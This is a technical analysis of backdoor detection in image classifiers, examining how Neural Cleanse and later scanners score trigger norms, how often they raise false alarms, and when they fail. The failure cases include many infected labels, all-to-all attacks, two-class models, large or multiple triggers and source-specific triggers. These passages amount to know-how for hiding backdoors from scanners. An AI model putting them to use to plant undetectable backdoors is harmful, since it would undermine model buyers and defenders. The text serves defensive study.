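Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, ran Neural Cleanse on ten clean GTSRB models built on MobileNet, a compact network design, and it classified six as backdoored. This is close to the 63% calculated by assuming normality, but it only weakly supports that assumption, because six out of ten is compatible with any true rate between about 26% and 88%.

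One remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of labels grows. *UMD* (2023), which presents a scanner for backdoors with several source and target classes, derives a threshold from the largest value that $N$ clean scores are likely to produce:

$$\theta=\Phi^{-1}\left((1-\beta)^{1/N}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm for the whole model, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations in a normal distribution. The last column of the table uses this formula with $\beta = 5\%$. In *UMD* itself, $N$ is the number of class pairs, and the scores are reciprocals of trigger sizes.

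A higher threshold also makes it easier to miss a backdoor. The stricter rule would still flag the official GTSRB example, whose index of 3.65 is above its threshold of 3.04. It would have missed the backdoored YouTube Face model, whose index in the full scan was 3.91, just below its threshold of 3.94.

### Norms that do not follow a normal distribution

The full scan of the backdoored YouTube Face model produced 23 false flags, where a normal distribution predicts 29. The difference is unremarkable, since the count would typically vary by about five either way. For the clean version of the same model, however, Wang and colleagues report that the label with the smallest trigger had an index below 2, so none of the 1,283 labels was low enough to be flagged. If the norms were independent and normally distributed, the chance of this would be less than one in a trillion.

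So the agreement for the backdoored model may be a coincidence. The two models have the same architecture and number of labels, yet one produced 23 false flags and the other none. The shape of the distribution evidently differs between models, so a defender cannot work out the false-flag rate from the number of labels alone.

The norms are unlikely to be normally distributed, because they cannot be negative, while a label that is hard to reach can have a norm several times the median. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the distribution is asymmetric, and cite work showing that the MAD can also be used on asymmetric distributions. This supports using the MAD as a measure of spread, but it does not justify the 95% figure, which still comes from the normal distribution.

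A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed, shows how large the effect can be. Its values are all positive and have a long right tail. If the median norm is 100 and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 0.3, the MAD is 20.0 and the scaled MAD is 29.7, which puts the cut-off at about 41. Only 0.14% of the norms fall below it, a seventeenth of the share for a normal distribution. With 1,283 labels, that is fewer than two false flags on average. About 6% of the norms are more than two scaled MADs above the median, but Neural Cleanse does not flag them.

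A clean model can also have more labels below the cut-off than the normal distribution predicts. This happens if a few classes are naturally easy to reach, so that their norms form a long tail on the left. The natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found could have this effect.

Some later scanners fit the clean values with a gamma distribution, which has only positive values and a long right tail, instead of a normal distribution. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) does this, as does *L-RED* (2020), which also adjusts for the number of classes. The false-alarm rate is still only as accurate as the fitted curve.

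### The highest possible index

Because norms cannot be negative, the anomaly index has an upper limit. The smallest possible norm is 0, so the greatest distance below the median is the median itself:

$$a_i\le\frac{M}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}}$$

In the GTSRB example, this limit is $64.47/13.24$, or 4.87. Even a trigger of a single faint pixel could not have scored higher.

For any label to have an index above 2, the limit itself must be above 2. This requires

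$$\text{MAD}<\frac{M}{2\times1.4826}\approx0.34\,M$$

If the unscaled MAD is more than about 34% of the median, Neural Cleanse cannot flag any label, however small its trigger. In the GTSRB example, the MAD is 8.93, or 14% of the median, which is well below this limit.

In some models, no norm is small enough to be flagged. Suppose that ten labels have norms of 1, 25, 35, 45, 55, 65, 85, 95, 110 and 130, and the label at 1 is the target of a backdoor with a single-pixel trigger, like those in the original BadNets experiments. The median is 60 and the MAD is 30, half of the median. The target's index is $59/44.5$, or 1.33, so Neural Cleanse would pass the model as clean, although the next smallest norm is 25 times as large as the target's.

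A recovered trigger always has some size, so the actual limit on the MAD is lower. If the target's norm is a quarter of the median, as in the GTSRB example, the MAD has to be below about 25% of the median. A higher threshold also lowers the limit. At 3.94, the threshold for 1,283 labels, the MAD has to be below 17% of the median even for a trigger of size 0.

A scanner's ability to detect a small trigger therefore depends partly on how much the norms of the clean labels vary. An attacker who controlled training could try to exploit this by making some clean labels easier to reach and others harder, without changing the trigger. The limit disappears if the scanner compares reciprocals of the norms, as *UMD* and *L-RED* do, because the reciprocal of a very small norm can be arbitrarily large. TABOR, a successor to Neural Cleanse, replaces the norm with a broader score.

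### Detection results in the 2019 evaluation

Wang and colleagues tested the complete procedure on the six backdoored models, each with one target label, and on their clean counterparts. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean models were below 2, so a threshold of 2 classified every model correctly.

| Model | Labels | Target flagged | Clean labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
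| MNIST | 10 | yes | 0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | yes | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | yes | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | yes | 0 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | yes | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | yes | 0 |

Neural Cleanse flagged 30 labels across the six models, and 6 of them were targets. On YouTube Face, only 1 of the 24 flagged labels was a target (about 4%), which is hard to reconcile with a 95% probability for each flagged label. The target always had the smallest norm, so a defender who looked only at the label with the smallest norm would have identified it each time.

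Wang and colleagues do not consider the extra flags a serious problem. They argue that these labels are more vulnerable than the others, which is useful to know, and that unlearning the recovered triggers for all flagged labels reduces accuracy by less than 1%. This is a reasonable answer for someone who plans to repair the model anyway, but it is less helpful to a buyer deciding whether to reject the model or an investigator trying to learn what the attacker intended.

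Neural Cleanse also replaces the white square in the four BadNets tasks with a square of randomly coloured pixels, which might have been harder for the optimizer to reconstruct. The method detected the backdoor in all four models. Unlearning with the recovered triggers then reduced the attack success rate to below 4.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 3.1%. For GTSRB, the paper reports that detection also worked as expected with other shapes, including triangles and checkerboards, but gives no figures. These tests suggest that the method does not depend on a plain white square, though all the triggers were still compact patches.

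Six models are too few to estimate an error rate. A scanner that missed 39% of backdoored models would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all six. The evidence on false alarms is thinner because the two Trojan Attack models come from the same clean network, which leaves only five distinct clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 45% of clean models would have about the same chance of flagging none of the five. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, a test would need at least 59 clean models and no false alarms.

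The models were not a random sample of those a defender might encounter, although these calculations treat them as one. All four BadNets models had a small white square as their trigger, and the researchers had tuned the attacks to succeed reliably. The evaluation shows that Neural Cleanse can detect strong backdoors with one target and a compact trigger, but it cannot establish how often the method would fail on models that someone else had trained.

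## Several infected labels, all-to-all attacks and models with few classes

Each backdoored model in the 2019 evaluation had a single target label, but an attacker can infect several labels, for instance by giving each its own trigger. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse had difficulty once more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. The median and the MAD cannot become arbitrarily wrong until nearly half of the values are wrong (their breakdown point), but fewer infected labels can still shift them enough for a backdoor to score below a threshold of 2.

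### How infected labels shift the median and the MAD

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is infected, that their norms lie far below all the others, and that the norms of clean labels follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Half of all labels lie below the overall median. The infected labels already make up $\varepsilon$ of that half, so clean labels supply only the remaining $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. As a share of the clean labels, this is $(\tfrac12-\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the median is therefore

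$$M=\mu+z\sigma,\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\tfrac12-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because the share is below one half, $z$ is negative and the median drops.

Half of all labels must also lie within one MAD of the median. The infected labels are too far away to count, so the MAD has to widen until it takes in enough clean ones. Writing the MAD as $d\sigma$, this means

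$$\Phi(z+d)-\Phi(z-d)=\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With the cut-off two scaled MADs below the median, an infected label must lie at least $(-z+2\times1.4826\,d)\,\sigma$ below the clean mean.

With 8 of 43 labels infected, $\varepsilon$ is 0.186 and $z$ is −0.29. The MAD must cover 61% of the clean labels instead of half, which gives $d=0.90$ and a scaled MAD of $1.34\sigma$. To be flagged, an infected label must therefore be $0.29+2\times1.34$, or about 3, standard deviations below the clean mean, compared with 2 when no labels are infected.

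The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of infected labels. The last column applies it to the official GTSRB example, where the target label had a norm of 16.12. Correcting that model's median and MAD for its one infected label gives a clean mean of about 64.9 and a standard deviation of about 12.9. All the figures are calculated under the assumptions above, not measured.

| Infected labels out of 43 | Drop in median | Scaled MAD | Distance needed below clean mean | Index of a label with norm 16.12 |
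|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03σ | 1.03σ | 2.1σ | 3.65 |
| 4 | 0.13σ | 1.13σ | 2.4σ | 3.23 |
| 8 | 0.29σ | 1.34σ | 3.0σ | 2.61 |
| 11 | 0.45σ | 1.60σ | 3.6σ | 2.09 |
| 12 | 0.51σ | 1.71σ | 3.9σ | 1.91 |
| 13 | 0.57σ | 1.85σ | 4.3σ | 1.73 |

Most of the loss in detection comes from the MAD, which is doubled in the cut-off. In this example, Neural Cleanse would still flag the infected labels if there were 11 but would miss them all if there were 12, or 28% of the labels. Smaller triggers would be only a little easier to detect. The mean trigger size for clean labels is about 5 standard deviations above zero, but with 15 infected labels the required distance is 5.2 standard deviations, so even a trigger of size 0 would be missed.

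### The limits that Wang and colleagues measured

Wang and colleagues infected increasing numbers of labels, each with a differently coloured trigger, and recorded how many Neural Cleanse could still detect. The last column of the table is again calculated from the formula above.

| Dataset | Labels | Most infected labels detected | Share | Distance needed at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 | 18.6% | 3.0σ |
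| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% | 4.1σ |
| MNIST | 10 | 3 | 30.0% | 4.2σ |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 | 36.9% | 5.7σ |

The GTSRB limit is lower than the 11 labels calculated for the official example. That calculation assumes that every infected label has the same small norm and that the clean norms don't change. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly when a network learns a dozen backdoors.

If the normal approximation is roughly right, the limits depend on how similar the clean labels' norms are, not only on the number of labels. For PubFig to reach its limit of 24 infected labels, their norms must have been 5.7 standard deviations below the clean mean. Since no norm can be negative, the standard deviation of the clean norms was at most about 17% of their mean, compared with 20% in the GTSRB example.

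On YouTube Face, the average attack success rate fell noticeably once more than 15.6% of the labels were infected, so some of the backdoors at the measured limit were weak. The other three models could learn a trigger for every label without losing accuracy on clean images, so an attacker can exceed the detection limit on those datasets without a visible drop in performance.

Wang and colleagues' search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and in the GTSRB run that they plotted, every infected label had a smaller norm than any clean one. The failure therefore lies in the comparison between labels. They suggest that a cautious defender inspect the recovered triggers by eye, or unlearn all of them without waiting for a detection result. Unlearning all the triggers in a GTSRB model with all 43 labels infected reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

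Adjusting the threshold would not fix the case in which every label is infected. Multiplying all the norms by the same number also multiplies the median, the MAD and every distance from the median by that number, so the anomaly indices stay the same. A model in which every label needs only a tiny patch can therefore have the same indices as a clean model in which every label needs a large patch.

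### All-to-all attacks with a shared trigger

The all-to-all attack on MNIST, in which one trigger turns each digit into the next, defeats both Neural Cleanse's search for a trigger and its comparison between labels. To test the label 4, Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that sends images of all the other digits to 4, but the attacker's trigger sends only 3s to 4. The patch may therefore have to be larger than the trigger, because it has to move most of the digits without help from the backdoor.

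*UMD* tested Neural Cleanse on a more general attack, in which the attacker pairs source and target labels at random. On CIFAR-10, the method flagged 30% of the backdoored models and 40% of the clean ones, so it could not tell them apart. On GTSRB, it flagged 35% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones. Half of the backdoored models had a faint X-shaped pattern as their trigger instead of a patch. Neural Cleanse does not look for such patterns, which probably lowered its detection rates. But the models with a single target label had the same mixture of triggers, and Neural Cleanse detected 55% of them on CIFAR-10 and 85% on GTSRB.

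### Why two classes always give an index of 0.67

Many practical classifiers have only two labels, such as "disease" and "no disease". Let their norms be $s_1<s_2$. The median is the midpoint, $(s_1+s_2)/2$, and both norms are at the same distance from it, $(s_2-s_1)/2$. The MAD is the median of these two equal distances, so it has the same value, and

$$a_1=a_2=\frac{(s_2-s_1)/2}{1.4826\,(s_2-s_1)/2}=\frac{1}{1.4826}\approx0.67$$

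With only two classes, the trigger norms cancel out of Neural Cleanse's anomaly index. The index is the same whether the smaller trigger is 1% or 99% of the size of the larger one, and the method can never flag either label. If the norms are equal, the index is zero divided by zero.

With three classes, the index does depend on the norms. The median is the middle norm, and the MAD is the smaller of the gaps on either side of it, so the smallest norm is flagged if the lower gap is more than 2.97 times the upper one. This can easily happen by chance when the two larger norms are close together. If a clean model's three norms were independent draws from a normal distribution, the model would be flagged about 23% of the time.

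### Testing the largest value against a fitted distribution

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* obtains more values to compare by searching every ordered pair of labels separately. A model with $K$ labels has $K(K-1)$ such pairs, which makes 90 values for CIFAR-10 instead of 10. The scanner targets faint triggers that the attacker adds to the whole image or to a few pixels, so it has no mask. It works as follows:

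1. For each source label $s$ and target label $t$, start from a change of zero and follow the gradient until the change sends 80% of the clean samples of $s$ to $t$.
2. Take the reciprocal $r_{st}$ of the size of each change, so that suspiciously small changes become large values.
3. Set aside the $K-1$ largest values. A single target label can account for at most $K-1$ pairs, one for each source label.
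4. Fit a gamma distribution to the other $(K-1)^2$ values. The fit allows for the cut at the upper end, because in a clean model the values set aside belong to the same distribution.
5. Calculate how likely it is that the largest of $K(K-1)$ clean values would be at least as large as the observed maximum.

If $G(r)$ is the share of the fitted distribution below $r$, the probability in the last step is

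$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

This is an order-statistic p-value, since it concerns the largest member of an ordered set. The exponent corrects for the number of comparisons. The scanner reports a backdoor if $p$ is below 0.05. With ten labels, a value that exceeds 99.9% of the fitted distribution gives $p=0.086$ and is not flagged, while one that exceeds 99.99% gives $p=0.009$ and is flagged.

The scanner must leave the largest values out when it fits the distribution. With them left out, it detected all 25 of the paper's CIFAR-10 models with a faint checkerboard trigger that worked on images of all nine other classes. When the distribution was fitted to all 90 values, the scanner detected only 52% of the models. Only 9 of those values came from infected pairs, but they stretched the distribution's tail enough that the maximum no longer stood out as an outlier.

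A second target label brings the problem back. It can add another $K-1$ infected pairs, and the scanner still sets aside only $K-1$ in total. A later version, in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020), takes each label in turn as the possible target, leaves out all the pairs that lead to it, fits the distribution to the rest and calculates a p-value for that label. It then corrects the smallest of these for having tried $K$ labels:

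$$p=1-(1-p_{\min})^K$$

This gives a cleaner separation when there is one target. With two targets, the pairs leading to one contaminate the fit when the scanner tests the other.

The scanner's actual false-alarm rate has been both lower and higher than the nominal rate. On 25 clean CIFAR-10 models, the original scanner raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.2, although five would be expected. In later tests in *UMD*, which calls it PT-RED, it flagged 80% of clean GTSRB models at a nominal rate of 5%. GTSRB has 1,806 ordered class pairs, and some traffic signs differ by little more than a digit, so even a clean model should have a few pairs where a very small change turns one class into the other. The original paper proposes a correction for pairs that the model already confuses on clean images, but acknowledges that two classes can be similar even if the model rarely confuses them.

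### Judging each class on its own

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, measure whether the smallest change that fools the model on one image also fools it on others, instead of comparing labels. In a clean model, such a change mostly exploits peculiarities of its image. In a backdoored model, the smallest change for many images is close to the trigger, which works on all of them.

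For a two-class model and a suspected target label, the procedure takes 20 clean samples of the other class. For each image, it searches for the smallest change that flips the model's prediction to the target label, applies that change to the other 19 images, and records which of them flip. It repeats the search from new random starting points until four rounds in a row add no new images to that record. The share of the other images that flip, averaged over the 20 samples, is the expected transferability (ET). If ET is more than one half, the procedure flags the label as infected.

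The threshold of one half comes from a short calculation. Draw two images $x$ and $y$ at random from the same class. The chance that a change found for $x$ works on $y$ is ET, and so is the chance of the reverse. Adding the two counts a pair of images twice if the changes transfer in both directions and once if they transfer in only one, so

$$2\,\text{ET}=1-P_{\text{neither}}+P_{\text{both}}$$

$$\text{ET}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left(P_{\text{both}}-P_{\text{neither}}\right)$$

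ET is therefore above one half exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than transfer in neither. This holds for any image size, network or type of trigger, so the method needs no clean models to set its threshold.

The claim that clean models fall below one half is empirical. Xiang and colleagues checked it on one clean model from each of six datasets, using 50 pairs of images per model. For most pairs, fooling the model on both images at once took a larger change than fooling it on either one alone.

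The theory gives only limited guarantees for backdoored models. One theorem guarantees an ET of 1, but only if the trigger is no larger than the search's margin of error. Another shows that transfer in both directions disappears as the search becomes exact, even for backdoored classes. Two images are rarely at exactly the same distance from the decision boundary, so the smaller of two perfect changes will fall just short on the other image. A perfect optimizer would therefore never produce an ET above one half, and the method works because real searches overshoot a little.

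In practice, it worked well on two-class models that Xiang and colleagues built from pairs of classes in the six datasets. Many of these models had both labels infected, and the researchers counted a detection only if the method identified every target label.

| Type of trigger searched for | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern added to the image | 136 of 145 | 0 of 145 |
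| Patch, using the Neural Cleanse loss | 103 of 105 | 14 of 145 |

The researchers searched each backdoored model using the method that matched its trigger type. A defender would not know the type and would have to run both searches, so every scan would include the patch search's false alarms. The researchers suspect that these false alarms come from classes whose images share a compact feature, which a small patch can imitate on any image. They traced missed backdoors mainly to searches that returned a pattern unrelated to the trigger.

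For models with more classes, the method pools the images of all labels except the suspected target. Ten five-class models built from CIFAR-10, each in three versions, allow a direct comparison with outlier scoring, because all three scanners search for the same kind of faint pattern and use three clean samples per class.

| Scoring | One target label | Two target labels | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|
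| Expected transferability | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Order-statistic p-value | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| MAD, threshold 2 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With two targets out of five labels, 40% of the labels are infected, which is more than Neural Cleanse could handle on any of the four datasets in 2019. The MAD also missed four of the ten models with a single target. The p-value method assumes one target and so sets aside only 4 of the 20 pairs. Its complete failure is to be expected, since up to 8 pairs are infected.

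Pooling the images makes the method unsuitable for an all-to-all attack with many labels. In a ten-class model, the shared trigger sends images from only one of the nine other classes to a given target. It transfers between two randomly drawn images only if both belong to that class, which is true of 1 in 81 pairs, so it can barely raise ET. The amount of computation is also an obstacle, because in the worst case it grows with the cube of the number of labels.

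### Finding groups of pairs that share a trigger

*UMD*, by Xiang, Xiong and Li, searches for a trigger separately for each pair of labels and tests whether the triggers transfer to other pairs. An all-to-all backdoor uses one trigger for many pairs, so a trigger recovered for the pair 3 → 4 should also turn a 7 into an 8. There is no reason to expect this of a pattern that exploits an accidental weakness between 3 and 4.

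1. The scanner recovers a trigger for every ordered pair of labels.
2. It applies each trigger to the source images of every other pair and records the share that ends up at that pair's target.
3. It starts a group with the two pairs that transfer best to each other and adds further pairs one at a time, allowing each source label only once. It keeps the group with the largest gap between the transfer inside it and the transfer to pairs outside.
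4. It calculates the median and the MAD of the reciprocal trigger sizes from the pairs outside the group, and measures how far the group's own median lies above them.

Even a clean model yields some group, so the last step is to test whether that group's triggers are unusually small. The spread is estimated without the suspected pairs, so they cannot inflate it in the way derived above. For ten labels and a group of ten pairs, the formula described earlier gives a threshold of 3.22.

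The table gives results for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. "All-to-all" stands for the random pairings described earlier.

| Scanner | CIFAR-10: clean models flagged | CIFAR-10: one target | CIFAR-10: all-to-all | GTSRB: clean models flagged | GTSRB: one target | GTSRB: all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 40% | 55% | 30% | 10% | 85% | 35% |
| PT-RED | 30% | 55% | 45% | 80% | 65% | 55% |
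| K-Arm | set to 5% overall | 100% | 45% | set to 5% overall | 100% | 75% |
| UMD | 10% | 90% | 95% | 10% | 95% | 100% |

The comparison favours UMD in two respects. UMD ran both a patch search and a search for faint patterns and flagged a model if either raised an alarm, so it covered both types of trigger in the test. It also had a higher false-alarm rate than K-Arm, although K-Arm had the advantage of a threshold chosen using models known to be clean or backdoored. UMD flagged 20% of clean models on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

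One experiment isolated the effect of the scoring by keeping the search fixed. On CIFAR-10 models with faint-pattern triggers, applying a MAD test directly to all the pairs detected every backdoor but also flagged all ten clean models. Adding the transfer scores without forming groups reduced the false alarms to six. The full procedure flagged one clean model and still detected 90 to 100% of the backdoored ones. Searching by pairs produces many small triggers in clean models, and grouping filters them out. With only ten clean models, one false alarm is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

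UMD assumes that all the infected pairs share a trigger. If each target has its own, as in the 2019 experiments with several infected labels, a trigger for one target will not transfer to the others, though the UMD paper reports that a simple extension covers this case. Using too many clean samples can also cause errors, because a trigger optimized on many images may pick up real features of the target class and then transfer between clean pairs with that target. On GTSRB, UMD runs 1,806 searches instead of 43, then computes about 3.3 million transfer scores. It cannot handle a two-class model, which has only two pairs, because it needs at least three pairs in the group and others outside it to compute the MAD.

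## Large triggers, several triggers for one label, and triggers limited to some classes

Neural Cleanse works most reliably when the trigger is small, is the only one for its target label and affects images of every class. Wang and colleagues tested how the method performs when each condition fails, using models they had poisoned themselves. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that attackers who know how trigger inversion works can also train backdoors that are harder to invert.

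### Triggers that cover much of the image

On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square from 4 × 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 × 16 pixels (25%), and the recovered trigger grew as well. Beyond 14 × 14 pixels (19%), the target label's norm was no longer distinct from those of the clean labels, and its anomaly index fell below 2. The largest detectable triggers covered 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. Larger triggers caused no additional false flags.

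This limit depends on the clean labels, whose norms largely determine the cut-off. If those norms are large, the cut-off is high and a bigger trigger can still fall below it. In the official GTSRB example, the cut-off is about 38. An opaque 6 × 6 square has a norm of 36 and a 7 × 7 square has a norm of 49, so the larger square would escape detection if the search returned it unchanged. The 14 × 14 square has a norm of 196. If the models in the size test had a similar cut-off, the search must have found a mask with less than a fifth of that norm. The method can therefore detect a large trigger only if part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor.

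Wang and colleagues regard the clean norms as a measure of how distinct the classes are, and expect them to be larger in models with more labels. This is plausible because a patch for a clean label has to overcome the features of every other class, but the three limits are only weak evidence for it. GTSRB has four times as many labels as MNIST but almost the same limit, and image size, colour and network also differ across the three cases.

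Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, also ran Neural Cleanse on triggers of different sizes. They published the precision of each recovered trigger (the share of its mask that lies on the attacker's trigger) and its recall (the share of the attacker's trigger that it covers). The recovered norm equals the original norm multiplied by the recall and divided by the precision. The table shows recovered norms calculated this way for square triggers in the top left corner.

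| Dataset | Attacker's square | Original norm | Recovered norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 6 × 6 | 36 | 49 |
| GTSRB | 10 × 10 | 100 | 72 |
| GTSRB | 14 × 14 | 196 | 98 |
| ImageNet | 20 × 20 | 400 | 27 |
| ImageNet | 60 × 60 | 3,600 | 231 |
| ImageNet | 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 380 |

The recovered triggers grew more slowly than the originals. On ImageNet, the largest square trigger covered 20% of the image, but the recovered trigger's norm was less than 1% of the image area.

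Guo and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse often missed backdoors in these tests, including on GTSRB at trigger sizes where Wang and colleagues had detected them. Trigger size cannot fully explain the misses, because for a 6 × 6 square in the bottom right corner of GTSRB images, the same calculation gives a recovered norm of 145, four times the original. The attacker's own trigger was a smaller patch that worked, but the search did not find it.

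Wang and colleagues note that people are more likely to notice a larger trigger, but acknowledge that an attacker might find ways to enlarge one without making it obvious. A pattern blended over a whole GTSRB image at 10% opacity changes each pixel only slightly, yet its mask norm is 102, more than the median clean norm in the official example. *Isolate Trigger* (2025), which presents a later defence, describes full-image triggers as significantly harder to detect and repair.

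A scanner with a fixed size limit doesn't depend on the clean norms, but the defender has to know a suitable limit for the type of model. K-Arm classifies a model as backdoored if its smallest recovered trigger has a norm below 300 for TrojAI models or 350 for ImageNet models. Shen and colleagues tried five limits between 100 and 500 on 40 TrojAI models, half of them backdoored. They explicitly excluded large triggers from the attacks K-Arm was meant to detect.

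### Several triggers for one label

An attacker can train several triggers, $T_1,\dots,T_k$, to activate the same target label $t$. If each works on all images, the smallest change that moves every image to $t$ is no larger than the smallest trigger:

$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\le\min_j|T_j|$$

Additional triggers therefore do not make the label harder to detect in principle, and one that is easier to find can make detection easier. They do make the model harder to repair, because the search returns only one mask and pattern per label. Once a patch works on 99% of images, adding a second trigger to it would increase the mask's norm with little benefit. A defender who unlearns only the recovered trigger may leave the others working.

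Wang and colleagues tested several triggers for one label on GTSRB, using nine white 4 × 4 squares placed in the four corners, along the four edges and in the centre. Each trigger had a success rate above 90%. A single run of Neural Cleanse identified and patched only one trigger. Three rounds of detection and unlearning brought the success rates of all nine below 5%. In similar tests, the rates fell below 1% on MNIST, 5% on YouTube Face and 4% on PubFig.

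Three rounds were enough for nine triggers, so unlearning one square must also have weakened others. The squares had the same size and colour, so the network could have used the same features to recognize them in different positions. Triggers that look different might need more rounds. The defender also does not know how many triggers there are, and will stop too early if the next one is too large to be flagged.

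Guo and colleagues planted two triggers for one class in both a GTSRB model and a 50-class ImageNet model. They scanned both models with Neural Cleanse and with their method, TABOR, which adds more penalties to the search. Both methods detected a backdoor in each model but recovered only one of its triggers. The researchers then unlearned the recovered trigger and searched again.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse, second search | TABOR, second search |
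|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | missed the remaining trigger | found the remaining trigger |
| ImageNet | missed the remaining trigger | missed the remaining trigger |

Guo and colleagues suggest that an accurately recovered trigger is enough to repair a model that classifies small images, but that larger images may also require a better patching method. Their evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two models. They also do not report how well the second trigger worked after unlearning, so where the second search found nothing, it is unclear whether the first repair removed both backdoors or the search missed the second. Wang and colleagues measured the success rate of every trigger after patching, so their test shows more clearly that the repair worked.

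A defender who doesn't have the attacker's triggers cannot make that measurement. Even testing all of them would not show that a repair had removed the backdoor, because Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found other patterns that still produced the target label over 90% of the time after repairs had reduced the original trigger's success to chance. Reese and colleagues also concluded from TrojAI that repairs can reduce the threat but cannot guarantee that a model is completely clean.

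### Triggers that affect only some classes

A backdoor can also be source-specific, meaning its trigger works only on images from certain classes. For example, a sticker might make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign but have no effect on other signs. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), trigger-reconstruction methods share the assumption that a trigger works on images of any class.

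The standard search has the same difficulty with a backdoor limited to some source classes as with an all-to-all attack. If a backdoor affects only one source class on MNIST, its trigger moves at most 11% of the images to the target label, so the search may need a patch as large as the one for a clean label.

Exempting a single class can break the guarantee that the smallest patch is no larger than the trigger. Suppose that a GTSRB trigger works perfectly on 41 of the 42 other classes and that each class has the same number of images. The trigger then moves 97.6% of images to the target label, which is below the 99% requirement. To reach 99%, the patch must also move 58% of the exempt class. Detection may still succeed, since the patch can rely on the backdoor for most images.

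*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse failed on an attack that affected one source class, flagging labels 0, 1 and 2 instead of the target, label 7. The restriction to one class may not have been the only cause of the failure, because the attack also used steganography to hide the trigger in the image instead of adding a visible patch.

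Wang and colleagues proposed searching every ordered pair of a source label and a target label $t$ separately, with the same loss but only the clean images of the source class, and then applying the same outlier test to the norms of all the pairs. This restores the bound for the affected pair, because the trigger works on the images used in the search. But it can also shrink the clean norms. A patch that moves images of every class to $t$ also moves those of any one class, so the smallest patch for a pair cannot be larger than the smallest patch for the whole label, apart from small differences due to the 99% threshold. The variant may therefore be worse at detecting large triggers.

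Searching every pair of source and target labels takes much longer than searching once per target label, because a model with $N$ labels has $N(N-1)$ such pairs. For YouTube Face, the number of searches rises from 1,283 to about 1.64 million. At the 14.6 seconds per search that Wang and colleagues measured for whole labels, the scan would take 278 days instead of 5.2 hours.

Measurements by Shen and colleagues confirm that searching every pair can be too slow in practice. Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a TrojAI model with 23 classes (506 pairs) within 15 hours. It also did not finish the pair search on ImageNet models with 1,000 classes, for which they mention a running time of two weeks. When they tested whole labels on ImageNet, each search took about 221 seconds. At that speed, searching all 999,000 pairs would take about seven years.

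Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation from a factor of $N$ to a factor of $\log N$, but they give no details and leave the evaluation to future work. One possible approach is to search groups of source classes and split any group that yields a small patch. But a large group with only one affected class would present the same difficulty as the standard search, so this approach could discard that class at the first step.

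The 2019 paper tests the pair variant in only one experiment. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor for one source–target pair in an MNIST model and report that detection and repair both succeeded. They give no anomaly index or success rate, and a single trial can't show how often the method would detect such backdoors.

The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate for clean models, which matters because the variant compares many more values. If clean norms were independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 2 would flag at least one of the 90 pairs in a clean MNIST model about 88% of the time, compared with 21% for ten labels.

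Some pairs of classes are naturally similar, which can also cause false alarms. In a clean TrojAI model, Shen and colleagues found a small patch that made the model classify one artificial traffic sign as another. The patch resembled the symbol in the middle of the second sign, and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored. They noticed that such pairs are usually easy to confuse in both directions, while a planted backdoor normally makes only one direction easy. They therefore extended K-Arm to search each suspicious pair in reverse as well and to favour pairs with a large difference between the two directions.

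K-Arm also saves time by first checking the model's scores on clean images. It keeps a source-target pair only if the target label's score is among the top 25% of labels for at least 90% of the source images. The reasoning is that training on poisoned images also makes the network associate ordinary features of the source class with the target label.

With this filter, K-Arm classified an average of 78% of models correctly in TrojAI rounds two to four. Adding the reverse search raised accuracy to 89% and the average scanning time from 138 to 278 seconds. On 13 ImageNet models, six of them with source-specific backdoors, the complete method made no errors, while Neural Cleanse with early selection classified only seven correctly. The reverse search could still miss a backdoor between two classes that are already similar, because both directions would then need only a small patch.

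## How settings, random starts and sample size change the verdict

The defender's choices can change the verdict as much as the attacker's. Repeating the search on the same model with a new random start or different settings can produce different mask norms. Two models trained in the same way, with the same trigger, can also have different anomaly indices. A test that scans each model once shows only the combined effect of these sources of variation.

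### How each choice reaches the verdict

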